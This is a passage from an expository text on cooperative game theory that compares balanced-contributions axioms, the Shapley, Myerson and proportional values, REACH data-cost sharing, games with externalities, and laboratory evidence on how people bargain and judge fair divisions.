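A drawback of the rule is that it uses only the earnings of the whole group and of groups with one player missing. The partners' pay would be the same if the senior could earn nothing alone, provided the larger groups earned as much as before. The rule also charges the silent partner, who adds nothing. If he joins the senior and junior 2, the three marginal contributions are 140, 80 and 0, which add up to 60 more than the firm earns, so each partner gives up 20. The senior gets 120, the junior gets 60, and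 the silent partner has to pay 20 even though he has done the firm no harm.

*Balanced Externalities and the Proportional Allocation of Nonseparable Contributions* (van den Brink, Chun and colleagues, 2021) gives a proportional version of the condition, which uses ratios instead of differences. Each player's payoff must be the same multiple of the total that the others lose when that player leaves. An efficient rule that meets this condition has to divide the worth of the whole group in proportion to marginal contributions. In the partners' case, the senior partner gets about 133.3 and the other two about 53.3 each, and each payoff is twice what the other two would lose if that partner left. The senior partner gets less than her Shapley payoff of 140, so a proportional rule does not always favour the more productive player.

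### Sharing safety data under REACH

Béal and colleagues apply their condition to cost sharing under REACH, the European Union's chemicals regulation, adopted in 2006. REACH bars companies from making or selling a substance in the EU until they have registered it with data on its properties. Companies that use the same substance have to join a forum and share the studies they already hold. The regulation requires them to share the costs in a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory way", but lets them choose the formula.

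In Dehez and Tellone's model, a group's cost is the price of replicating every study that none of its members holds. Together the companies hold every study, so their joint cost is zero, and the only question is who should compensate whom.

- Under the Shapley value, every company pays an equal share of the cost of all the studies into a fund, and the fund repays the cost of each study to its owners in equal parts.
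- The equal allocation of non-separable costs does the same, but only for studies that a single company holds.

Suppose company A alone holds a study worth 120, A and B both hold another worth 90, and C holds nothing.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | receives 95 | pays 25 | pays 70 |
| Equal allocation of non-separable costs | receives 80 | pays 40 | pays 40 |

Under the second rule, nobody pays for the study that A and B both hold. Competition would produce the same result if C could get the two owners to undercut each other. Under the Shapley value, C pays 30 for the study, and A and B receive 15 each.

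Neither uniqueness theorem holds in this setting, which requires the companies to hold every needed study between them. If A leaves, the remaining companies lack a study, so their game no longer meets that requirement. Both conditions therefore apply only when no company holds a study alone. This makes them so weak that a rule under which no company ever pays another satisfies both, along with efficiency.

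Béal and colleagues restore uniqueness with two more axioms. The first, pooling, is additivity for separate sets of studies. The second, equal concessions, applies when every study has a single owner, and requires all the companies to give up the same amount from the best compensation each could claim. With efficiency and these two axioms, balanced contributions gives the Shapley value, and equal average impact gives the other rule. The two rules agree on every study with one owner, so a forum that accepts the shared axioms only has to decide whether a company deserves payment for a study that someone else could have supplied.

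### Which part demands equality

Balanced contributions ties the payoffs in a game to the payoffs in its subgames, and it requires players' impacts on each other to be equal in money. The independence of order behind the potential helps to separate these two requirements. It also holds when players leave one at a time, if one adds up what each was receiving on leaving. *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games (2025)* proves that this total is the same in every order, for any group of leavers, exactly when the value has balanced contributions.

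The rival rules have the same independence of order once the payoffs are measured differently, as the totals for the senior and junior 2 show:

| Rule | What is combined | Senior leaves first | Junior leaves first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | Payoffs, added | 140 + 20 = 160 | 50 + 110 = 160 |
| Weighted Shapley value, weights 3, 1, 1 | Payoffs divided by weight, added | 56.7 + 20 = 76.7 | 35 + 41.7 = 76.7 |
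| Proportional Shapley value | Payoffs divided by stand-alone worth, added | 2.2 + 1 = 3.2 | 1.6 + 1.6 = 3.2 |
| Proportional value | Payoffs, multiplied | about 3,657 | about 3,657 |

All four rules share the tie to subgames, so arguments for that tie, such as the appeal of a potential or of a total that doesn't depend on who goes first, give no reason to prefer the Shapley value. The claim of equality comes from adding plain payoffs, which assumes that a unit of money counts the same whoever loses it. Critics who raise the productivity objection reject that assumption.

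The bargaining-position objection is to the link between two players' impacts on each other, even when the players are weighted. Under the bidding outcome, if the seller leaves first and buyer 3 follows, the seller gets 1 and buyer 3 gets 0, for a total of 1. If buyer 3 leaves first and the seller follows, buyer 3 gets 0 and the seller gets 1/2, for a total of 1/2. Dividing each player's payoffs by a fixed weight cannot make these totals equal, because buyer 3 gets 0 in both orders while the seller's payoff changes.

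## What it means for a player to leave

Every version of balanced contributions so far takes the worths of the remaining groups from the original game, and those worths depend on an assumption about how players leave. In the market game, the two buyers together are worth 0 because the seller takes the item with her. Suppose instead that the item stays behind when she leaves and any buyer can use it. Every group with a buyer is then worth 1. The seller adds nothing to any group, so her Shapley payoff falls from 2/3 to 0 and each buyer's rises from 1/6 to 1/2, though balanced contributions holds in both versions.

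Ferrières (2016) argues in *Four essays on the axiomatic method* that axioms compare the actual game with imagined alternatives, so the results depend on which alternatives the theorist allows. One of his examples is a player who leaves "empty-handed or not". A player might also break with one person but not the others, stay but stop contributing, or leave to work with someone else.

### Breaking a link or withdrawing

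In 1977, three years before his paper on conferences, Myerson studied a smaller step than leaving, which is breaking a link with one other player. In his model, some pairs of players are directly linked, and players can cooperate if a chain of links connects them. Groups with no connection to each other earn their worths separately. A rule is component efficient if every connected group shares out exactly what it earns, and fair if breaking a link changes the payoffs of the two players it joins by the same amount. Myerson proved that exactly one rule, now called the Myerson value, meets both conditions.

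The Myerson value is the Shapley value of the game in which each group's worth is the total that its connected parts can earn. If junior 3 had no links, for example, the partners would earn 160 + 20 = 180 instead of 240, divided as 110, 50 and 20.

If all three partners are linked to each other, they get 140, 50 and 50 as before. Suppose the senior and junior 2 break their link. They can still work together through junior 3, but without him they earn only 80 + 20 = 100. Their dividend of 60 as a pair becomes a dividend of the whole firm. The senior gets 80 + 30 + 20 = 130 and junior 2 gets 20 + 20 = 40, so each loses 10. Junior 3 gets 20 + 30 + 20 = 70.

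If the senior or junior 2 withdrew entirely, the other would lose 30 instead of 10. The losses are equal under both threats, and Myerson showed in 1980 that this is no coincidence. Let g be a network, let g′ be the same network without the link between i and j, and let g∖j be the network in which j has no links at all. Once j has given up every link, it makes no difference whether j used to have one with i. Balanced contributions in the two networks therefore gives

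$$f_i(g)-f_i(g\setminus j)=f_j(g)-f_j(g\setminus i),$$

$$f_i(g')-f_i(g\setminus j)=f_j(g')-f_j(g\setminus i).$$

Subtracting the lower equation from the upper one gives f_i(g) − f_i(g′) = f_j(g) − f_j(g′), which is fairness. For the senior and junior 2, the impacts are 30 with the link and 20 without it, and the difference of 10 is what each loses when the link breaks. Conversely, the Myerson value is the only component-efficient rule that is fair, and it has balanced contributions. Among component-efficient rules, the two conditions therefore select the same one.

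In *Bargaining in Networks and the Myerson Value*, each linked pair of players negotiates over the difference between their final payoffs. Both players name a price, and the one with the higher price makes a single offer. If the other player refuses, the proposer pays that price, the link disappears, and the talks start again on the remaining network. The only equilibrium outcome is the Myerson value. Here a refusal removes one link, whereas in Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure it can remove the proposer from the game. If every pair is linked, both procedures lead to the Shapley value.

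### Staying without contributing

A partner may stay on but stop being useful. Béal, Ferrières and colleagues (2015), in *Axiomatic characterizations under players nullification*, model this by giving every group that contains player j the worth it would have without j:

$$v^{j}(S)=v(S\setminus j).$$

They call this nullification. Player j is still there to receive or make payments, and the condition compares the same players before and after:

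$$f_i(v)-f_i(v^{j})=f_j(v)-f_j(v^{i}).$$

Together with efficiency, this allows the Shapley value plus a fixed transfer for each player, where the transfers add up to zero and do not depend on the worths. For example, the senior could pay each junior 20 on top of the Shapley payoffs, which gives 100, 70 and 70. If junior 2 became unproductive, the senior would get 110 − 40 = 70, a loss of 30. If the senior became unproductive, junior 2 would get 20 + 20 = 40, also a loss of 30. The transfers affect neither loss because they stay the same. But an unproductive senior would still have to pay the juniors 40 in total, out of a Shapley payoff of zero.

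Myerson's theorem rules out such transfers because removing players one after another ends with a single player, and efficiency fixes that player's payoff. If players are nullified instead, everyone is still present at the end, with nothing to share. Efficiency then requires only that the payoffs add up to zero, and those payoffs carry over to every other game. If a further axiom gives everyone zero when every group is worth zero, only the Shapley value remains.

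Béal and colleagues suggest that the transfers could reduce inequalities that have nothing to do with the game. If the senior has savings of 90 and each junior has 30, transfers of −40, 20 and 20 bring everyone's savings to the average of 50. That may be a good reason to redistribute, but it is separate from equal impacts, which the transfers don't change.

Nullification matters much more when the condition requires only equal average impact. With removal, that condition led to the equal allocation of non-separable costs and paid the partners 160, 40 and 40. With nullification, efficiency and equal pay for identical players, it leads to 200, 20 and 20. The new rule pays the full dividend of a group to each of its members, and charges the excess to the players outside the group. The senior and junior 2 therefore get 60 each from their joint dividend, and junior 3 has to pay 60. The same happens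 with the juniors swapped, so each junior gains 60 and loses 60, while the senior gains 120. (A dividend that belongs to all the players is split equally.)

Under this rule, if junior 2 became unproductive, he would have to pay 60, the senior would get 140 and junior 3 would get 80. In the market game, the seller gets 5/3 and each buyer pays 1/3 for taking part. Béal and colleagues describe the rule as overpaying productive players and taxing unproductive ones.

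The two conditions give such different results because the rules treat a player who adds nothing differently. Under the Shapley value, he has no effect on anyone else's payoff, so it makes no difference to the others whether he leaves or just stops contributing. The equal allocation of non-separable costs charges even this player a share, so his presence changes what the others pay.

A senior partner who stops cooperating would normally still earn her 80. In their paper on the proportional Shapley value, Béal and colleagues consider a player who keeps the stand-alone worth but adds nothing beyond it:

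$$\hat v^{\,j}(S)=v(S\setminus j)+v(\{j\})\quad\text{for every group } S \text{ that contains } j.$$

They call this dummification. It is what happens in a communication network to a player who loses every link, since such a player can still work alone. Their condition compares the impacts relative to stand-alone worths:

$$\frac{f_i(v)-f_i(\hat v^{\,j})}{v(\{i\})}=\frac{f_j(v)-f_j(\hat v^{\,i})}{v(\{j\})}.$$

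This condition gives the proportional Shapley value when combined with efficiency and a requirement that players receive their stand-alone worths if no group gains by cooperating. Under this value, a player who adds only a stand-alone worth doesn't affect anyone else's payoff, so the others lose as much when a partner stops cooperating as when that partner leaves.

The extra requirement plays the same part as the axiom about the empty game. It is needed because dummifying every partner leaves all three players in the game with a total of 120, which efficiency alone would let them divide in any way. The result is proportional because the condition divides the differences by the stand-alone worths. If it compared the plain differences instead, the same argument would lead to the Shapley value.

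### When a group's worth depends on the outsiders

A transferable-utility game assigns each group of players a single worth, regardless of what the other players do. This describes rival firms poorly, because their profits depend on whether their competitors merge. In 1963, Thrall and Lucas introduced games in which a group's worth can depend on how the outsiders divide into groups. Economists call such effects externalities. When a player leaves a game with externalities, we cannot simply derive the subgame among the remaining players from the original game.

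Suppose player 4 leaves a four-player game. To describe the game that remains, we need to know what player 1 can earn alone while players 2 and 3 work together. The original game gives one amount for when player 4 works alone and another for when player 4 works with 2 and 3, but none for when player 4 is absent.

The subgame therefore has to be constructed, and theorists have proposed many ways to do it. A sensible method should give the same result whatever the order in which players leave, but this still allows many possibilities. Casajus and colleagues take an average over the places where the missing player might have gone. In the example, player 4 is equally likely to stay alone, to join player 2 or to join player 3. Since 2 and 3 are already together, joining either leads to the same group of three. With a vertical bar in front of the outsiders' groups,

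$$w_{-4}(1\mid 23)=\tfrac13\,w(1\mid 23,\,4)+\tfrac23\,w(1\mid 234).$$

This random sorting gives the potential its concrete meaning, and Casajus and colleagues use it because that meaning still holds when there are externalities.

They illustrate the method with four identical firms that compete by choosing how much to produce. Firms in a cartel act as one, so profits depend only on how many cartels there are. Suppose a single cartel of all four firms would earn 900. Two cartels would then earn 400 each, three would earn 225 each, and four separate firms would earn 144 each. If firm 4 leaves and firms 2 and 3 work together, firm 1 has a worth of 225/3 + 2 × 400/3, or about 342. Casajus and colleagues write that a removed player "casts a shadow on the subgame". In this example, the three remaining firms would earn 900 together if they had the market to themselves. Their worth is only 400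 because firm 4 still competes with them after leaving the talks.

With subgames defined in this way, only one value again satisfies both balanced contributions and efficiency. Feldman introduced it in his doctoral thesis in 1996, and Inés Macho-Stadler, David Pérez-Castrillo and David Wettstein characterised it in 2007. It is the Shapley value of an averaged game, in which each group's worth is its average over all the ways the outsiders might sort themselves under the same random process. Casajus and colleagues prove that removing a player before averaging gives the same game as removing the player afterwards. Since the Shapley value has balanced contributions in the averaged game, this value has them in the original game.

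In an example from the economist Eric Maskin, three players can provide a public good. A player who works alone earns 0 if the others also work alone, but earns 9 if the other two cooperate, because he benefits from the good they provide. Players 1 and 2 earn 12 together, players 1 and 3 earn 13, players 2 and 3 earn 14, and all three earn 24.

If player 3 leaves, there is an even chance that he would have joined player 2 rather than stayed alone, so player 1's stand-alone worth is 4.5. By the same reasoning, the stand-alone worths of both remaining players are 4.5 whoever leaves, and any pair splits its earnings equally. Player 1 therefore gets 6 with player 2 and 6.5 with player 3, and players 2 and 3 get 7 each with one another. Equal impacts require

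$$f_1-6.5=f_2-7\quad\text{and}\quad f_1-6=f_3-7.$$

Since the payoffs add up to 24, they are 7.5, 8 and 8.5.

### Withdrawing when the network matters

*Balanced Contributions in Networks and Games with Externalities* (Huettner, 2026) combines externalities with links. The worth of a connected group may depend on the whole network, including links among outsiders. A player leaves by giving up every link, which removes the need to guess where that player would go. The balanced contributions property applies to each pair of directly linked players.

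In Huettner's example, player 3 gets a dollar whenever players 1 and 2 have a link, and nothing else earns anything. If that is the only link, player 3 is connected to no one and keeps the dollar. Now suppose that players 1 and 3 form a link as well.

- Under the threat of withdrawal, player 3 would get nothing if player 1 gave up his links, because the dollar would disappear. Player 1 would get nothing if player 3 gave up his link. The two must lose equal amounts, so their payoffs must be equal. The same reasoning applies to players 1 and 2, and each of the three gets 1/3.
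- Under the threat to break one link, player 3 would be alone again if he and player 1 broke theirs. He would get the whole dollar and player 1 would get nothing, so player 3 must get one dollar more than player 1 now. If players 1 and 2 broke their link, both would get nothing, so their payoffs must be equal. The payoffs are 0, 0 and 1.

Myerson's proof that withdrawal leads to the same rule as link-breaking fails here. It applies balanced contributions to players 1 and 3 with and without their link. Without the link, player 1's withdrawal still costs player 3 a dollar, but player 3's withdrawal costs player 1 nothing. Component efficiency prevents them from equalizing these losses, because player 3 is then a separate group and keeps what it earns.

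The withdrawal rule reflects the fact that player 3's income depends on what player 1 does, but it also gives player 3 a good reason never to talk to player 1. Myerson's guarantee that a new conference never hurts its members does not hold under this rule. Although merging does no harm in this example, the new link costs player 3 two-thirds of his dollar.

The result also changes if players 1 and 3 are connected only through a go-between. Suppose player 1 has links with players 2 and 4, and only player 4 has a link with player 3. Player 3 would keep the dollar if player 4 withdrew, so he must get one dollar more than player 4. Players 1, 2 and 4 must get equal amounts, so each gets nothing and player 3 gets the dollar. Player 1 can destroy the dollar in both cases, but player 3 loses most of his income if their link is direct and nothing if it is indirect.

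Huettner shows that such conflicts are unavoidable once there are externalities:

- No component-efficient rule can have balanced contributions between every two connected players. In the network with the go-between, player 1's withdrawal would cost player 3 a dollar, while player 3's withdrawal would cost player 1 nothing.
- No component-efficient rule can satisfy both fairness and balanced contributions between directly linked players.

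However, exactly one component-efficient rule has balanced contributions between directly linked players. Uniqueness is easy to prove. In a connected group of five players, four links are enough to connect everyone, and the condition on those four links fixes every difference between payoffs. Together with the group's worth, these differences determine all five payoffs. Existence is harder to prove because the group may have more links, and the condition must hold for those too. Huettner solves this by showing that any mismatch around a circle of links is a sum of mismatches in smaller networks, so there is no mismatch if the condition holds in all the smaller networks.

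The rule has no known potential and no known formula in terms of marginal contributions or dividends. Huettner thinks the reason is structural, because the potential relies on balanced contributions between all pairs of players.

### Two extensions that disagree

If every player has a link with every other, the network no longer limits who can cooperate. Huettner's rule then gives each group the worth it has when all outsiders work alone, because players who leave give up all their links, including those to others who have left. The rule pays players the Shapley value of the resulting game, which is the externality-free value that Pham Do and Norde proposed in 2007 and de Clippel and Serrano characterised in 2008.

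In Maskin's game, this also gives 7.5, 8 and 8.5. (Casajus and colleagues report 43/6, 44/6 and 45/6, but these add up to 22 instead of 24.) The two values agree because all three players benefit equally from the others' cooperation. If only player 1 could benefit, the averaging method would give 9, 7.25 and 7.75, while the externality-free value would still give 7.5, 8 and 8.5. Under the averaging method, player 1 gets more for joining because he could do well by staying out. The externality-free value doesn't reflect that option, because its calculation leaves out the case where player 1 is alone and the other two cooperate.

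The dollar example separates the methods more clearly. Suppose all three players have links with each other:

| What leaving means | Payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|
| Breaking one link | 0, 0, 1 |
| Giving up all links and working alone | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Staying alone or joining someone else at random | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 |

With averaging, player 3 is worth 1/2 on his own, because there is an even chance that players 1 and 2 work together without him. If everyone who leaves works alone, player 3 can never count on the dollar without the others, so he has no better claim to it than they do.

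All three rules reduce to the Shapley value when there are no externalities, so Myerson's theorem gives no reason to prefer one of them. The choice depends on what a player would do after leaving. Working alone is a natural assumption if partners sign exclusive contracts and a departure cancels them all. Averaging is more natural if people who leave can find new partners, but it still assumes equal chances. A firm that left a cartel would choose its next allies by what it could earn with them, and neither method takes this into account.

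## What people do in experiments

Economists can argue at length about what a player would do after leaving. In a laboratory, the experimenter simply decides what each participant gets if the talks fail, and equal impacts then make a definite prediction. Suppose two people can share a total of 1, and would get d₁ and d₂ without an agreement. Equal impacts give person 1

$$x_1=\tfrac12(1+d_1-d_2).$$

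Person 1 should get 0.05 more if d₁ rises by 0.1, and 0.05 less if d₂ rises by 0.1. Under equal division, neither change should affect person 1's share.

John Nash's bargaining solution and its best-known rivals make the same prediction when people divide money and are neutral towards risk. A measured response of one half would therefore support all of these theories. Their predictions differ only when the bargainers can't exchange money one for one.

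### Dividing a dollar

When Myerson wrote that experiments had confirmed the importance of equal gains, he cited a 1974 study by Nydegger and Owen, in *Two-Person Bargaining*. They paid 60 male students a dollar each for coming and seated them in pairs, with something more to divide if they could agree:

- Ten pairs divided a second dollar however they liked.
- Ten pairs divided a second dollar, but one partner could take at most 60 cents.
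- Ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, worth 2 cents each to one partner and 1 cent each to the other, and could not pay each other afterwards.

All thirty pairs split the money equally. The pairs with chips gave 20 to the partner with the better rate and 40 to the other, so each earned 40 cents. They could have earned 120 cents in total by giving every chip to the partner with the better rate.

The case with chips is informative because the rules predict different divisions. Nash's solution and Hart and Mas-Colell's bargaining procedure both give each partner 30 chips, worth 60 cents to one and 30 cents to the other. Myerson's rule gives each partner 40 cents, which is what every pair chose.

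The results from the thirty pairs, however, do not show that people want equal gains rather than equal payoffs. Every participant would have received nothing more without an agreement, so equal gains were also equal payoffs. To distinguish the two preferences, an experiment would have to give one partner a better alternative to agreement than the other.

### Unequal alternatives

In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) randomly drew each bargainer's alternative to a deal in every round, from 5% to 45% of the total, and showed both alternatives to both bargainers. Some participants each made a single demand simultaneously and got what they asked for if the demands fitted within the total. Others exchanged proposals freely until time ran out. For each unit of change in either alternative, people's payoffs changed by about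 0.2 in the demand game and about 0.3 in free bargaining, compared with the 0.5 that equal gains require.

One possible reason is that nobody had done anything to deserve a good alternative. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, therefore had 176 participants at the University of Aberdeen earn theirs. For five minutes, each person used a key to turn strings of letters into numbers, at 15 pence per string. Pairs then bargained over £10. Half of the participants always got shorter strings. As a result, in about a quarter of the pairs, one person earned an alternative worth more than £5 and would have lost money by agreeing to an equal split.

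For pairs who agreed, the table shows the sum of how strongly a person's payoff responded to their own alternative and how strongly it responded to the other person's. If both people gain equally from agreeing, this sum should be 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

| | Neither alternative above half of the total | One alternative above half of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 0 | 0 |
| Outside-option principle | 0 | 1 |
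| Equal gains | 1 | 1 |
| Measured with single demands | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Measured in free bargaining | 0.68 | 0.87 |

In the partnership game, a combined response of 0.68 would give the senior about 100 and a single junior about 60. The senior would gain 20 and the junior 40 from working with each other, instead of 30 each.

0.87 is close enough to 1 that Anbarci and Feltovich could not reject the hypothesis that players make full use of their bargaining power. But the outside-option principle also predicts 1 in that column, with all of it coming from the response to the stronger player's alternative, so the sum does not distinguish between these two theories.

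The column with modest alternatives can distinguish the two theories, and neither fits it well. People responded to their alternatives far more than the principle allows, but less than equal gains require. Much of the shortfall from equal gains comes from the appeal of an even split. In free bargaining, 42% of agreements were exactly even splits when neither alternative exceeded half of the total, compared with 8% when one did.

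Earlier experiments with other designs also found a partial response. Anbarci and Feltovich report that Sven Fischer, Werner Güth and Kerstin Pull found about three quarters of the predicted response in 2007, in a demand game where each player also named a fallback demand. Lawrence Kahn and Keith Murnighan's 1993 experiment came closer to the bargaining procedures that theorists use to justify equal gains. Their participants made alternating offers in 32 versions of a game, which differed in the risk of breakdown, the second player's outside option and three other features. Depending on the measure, behaviour responded 48% to 88% as much as theory predicted.

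### Giving up money for an equal split

Some people accept an equal split even when it costs them money. Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, asked 102 participants in Paris and 108 in Tokyo to play the owners of chicken farms. Each pair met only once and had five minutes to divide 150 hens. They could chat and make any proposals they liked. Participants earned a euro cent or a yen for every egg. The farms differed in eggs per hen, taxes, and the number of hens each owner would get without a deal.

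In one of the twelve situations, owner A's hens laid two eggs each and owner B's laid one. Without a deal, A would get 90 hens and B would get 30, which meant earnings of 180 and 30. The theories disagree sharply about what they should agree on:

| Rule | A's hens | A's earnings | B's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division of earnings | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Outside-option principle | 90 | 180 | 60 |
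| Equal gains | 100 | 200 | 50 |

In this situation, 52% of agreements gave somebody less than they would have earned by refusing. An equal split, for example, cost A 80 of the 180 that A would have earned by refusing. Theories based on threats can't explain such a deal, because A could do better by walking away. But equal splits were rare where they would have cost one owner at least 62% of what refusing would pay.

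Over all twelve situations, people most often agreed on equal division. The outside-option principle was closest on average to what people agreed, followed by equal gains. Nash's solution and division in proportion to the disagreement payoffs were both further away. Nash's solution fails for the same reason as with the poker chips, which is that people compare earnings and not hens. This gives some support to the common unit that equal gains need, even if people do not then equalise the gains.

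The defence of equal impacts as a balance of threats is weak if nobody would carry out a costly threat. About one pair in seven failed to agree, although every situation offered deals that would have benefited both owners. In 64% of these failures, the owner with the worse alternative refused to earn less than the other, even after being offered more than they would earn without a deal. So people sometimes carry out threats that cost them money, but these owners were holding out for equal earnings, not equal gains from the deal.

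### Earned positions and earned totals

People in Aberdeen did not respond much more strongly to earned alternatives than people in 2013 did to assigned ones, at least when neither alternative exceeded half of the total. The two experiments differed in too many other ways for a clean comparison. Anbarci and Feltovich cite a later experiment by Feltovich that varied only how people got their alternatives. People there responded more strongly to alternatives they had earned, and the difference was small but significant.

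In the Aberdeen data, effort helped a person in bargaining only by improving their alternative. Two people could have the same alternative after encoding different numbers of letters, because some got longer strings. Once the alternatives are taken into account, the number of letters encoded made no significant difference to the agreement. A difference of 29 letters, the gap between a fairly good and a fairly poor performance, changed the agreement by at most about 1% of the total.

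In that experiment, people earned their alternatives, but the experimenter provided the £10. The proportional rules have more appeal when the partners produce the total themselves. In *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, pairs bargained over a surplus they had produced jointly. When the task was easy, every pair agreed and most split equally if the surplus was high, but many pairs failed to agree if it was low. The equal splits are evidence against proportional sharing only to the extent that the partners had contributed different amounts, and on an easy task they may not have.

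### What neutral people think fair

Bargainers have their own money at stake, so their agreements reflect bargaining strength and nerve as well as ideas of fairness. In *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, de Clippel and Rozen (2020) instead asked people with no stake in the outcome to divide money among three recipients. They told these people what each subgroup of the recipients could earn and asked them to divide what all three could earn together. The people deciding got a dollar per decision whatever they chose.

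The experiment, run at Brown University, had three versions:

- In the quiz version, with 89 people deciding, the recipients answered trivia questions to collect objects such as a left shoe or a bicycle wheel. Objects that matched were worth money, so the recipients could earn something only by combining their baskets.
- In the version without a quiz, with 112 people deciding, chance assigned the same baskets.
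- In the musicians version, 85 people decided how an imaginary trio should share its fee, given what each duo could earn. The amounts were ten times larger, but nobody received them.

In the quiz and chance versions, the recipients were real, and one randomly chosen decision determined what they took home.

One of the seven games is the market game multiplied by 40, with recipient 1 in the seller's position. The table gives average choices as percentages of the total.

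| | Seller | First buyer | Second buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Quiz | 44.3 | 28.6 | 27.2 |
| Chance | 45.8 | 27.9 | 26.3 |
| Musicians | 54.2 | 22.3 | 23.5 |
| Shapley value | 66.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Core | 100 | 0 | 0 |

In every version of every game, the average choice lies between equal division and the Shapley value, and its position between the two barely changes from game to game. A mixture of 37% Shapley value and 63% equal division fits the average choices in both the quiz and the chance versions. Among the musicians, the weight on the Shapley value rises to 61%. Each mixture accounts for about 98% or 99% of the variation in average choices.

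It made no difference whether the recipients had earned their baskets, possibly because the people deciding did not know how hard the quiz was. The story about musicians moved choices much further towards the Shapley value, so the weight is not a fixed measure of what people think is fair.

### Which axioms people follow

The people deciding broke Shapley's null-player axiom, which gives nothing to a player who adds nothing to any group, but on average they kept his other axioms. In another game, recipients 1 and 2 earned $60 together and recipient 3 added nothing to any group. Only about a third of the people deciding gave recipient 3 nothing, and the average gift was $11.34 in the quiz version and $13.00 in the chance version. The average allocations satisfied additivity in nearly every test. Efficiency held automatically because people had to hand out the whole total. De Clippel and Rozen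 prove that, for games like these, only combinations of the Shapley value and equal division satisfy efficiency, symmetry and additivity.

These averages hide disagreement between people. When each person is classified as putting a weight of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 on the Shapley value, 38% of people in the quiz version are at 0, which is equal division, and only 5% are at 1, the Shapley value itself. Among the musicians, 20% are in each of these two groups. Very few people consistently followed the nucleolus, a rule that always picks a division in the core if there is one, and that gives the seller everything in the market game. In a game with a less extreme core, which gives the first musician $300 of $500, 21 of the 85 people chose exactly that division. Only 5 of those 21 went on to give the whole $400 in the market game to the musician in the seller's role.

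### Testing equal impact itself

These results concern payoffs in a single game, but testing equal impact requires payoffs from two. The game with the unproductive recipient serves as the second, because it is the market game with one buyer who stays but no longer wants the item. Its amounts are 50% larger, so the comparison assumes that people would divide $40 in the same proportions as $60.

In the quiz version, the player in the seller's role gets $17.70 with two useful buyers and would get about $16.20 if one of them were useless, so the second buyer is worth about $1.50 to the seller. Each buyer gets about $11 and would get nothing if the seller were useless, so the seller is worth about $11 to each buyer. Under the Shapley value, both figures would be $6.67. The musicians come proportionally closer to equal contributions, with about $51 against about $92, where the Shapley value gives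 $67 for both.

If the second buyer left altogether, the seller and the remaining buyer would be interchangeable, and nearly everyone in these experiments split equally among interchangeable people. The seller would then get $20, more than the $17.70 she gets with two buyers. The second buyer's presence would therefore lower her pay while her presence raised his, which violates even the weak requirement that two players affect each other in the same direction.

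Yokote, Kongo and Funaki's weaker condition, which applies only to players who add the same amount to the whole group, fits people's decisions much better. The people deciding treated the two buyers almost identically, but they did not think that a seller and a buyer should have an equal impact on each other.

### Three people dividing for themselves

People choose differently when they receive a share of what they divide. de Clippel and Rozen describe an experiment that John Nash, Rosemarie Nagel, Axel Ockenfels and Reinhard Selten published in 2012, in which three players played the same game 40 times. In each round, a selection procedure put one of them in charge of dividing the group's earnings. That player either took the largest share or split the earnings equally, so the division varied widely with who was in charge. Unlike a proposer in Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure, the person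 in charge had the final say, and so kept the advantage of being in charge.

### When people can earn something alone

In all seven of de Clippel and Rozen's games, a recipient alone earned nothing. This kept the numbers simple but left out the dispute between the senior partner and a junior. Two crowdsourced experiments, with 75 and 74 participants, used the same approach but varied what each of the three recipients could earn alone. The participants' divisions were very consistent with one another but had little to do with the Shapley value. They gave much more weight than the Shapley value does to what each recipient could earn alone, and they violated additivity and the null-player axiom.

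The productivity objection predicts this extra weight on individual earnings. Proportional rules also violate additivity, but many other rules do too, so the result does not show that people divide in proportion. It does suggest that the support for additivity among the musicians and the quiz-takers depended partly on the use of games in which nobody could earn anything alone.
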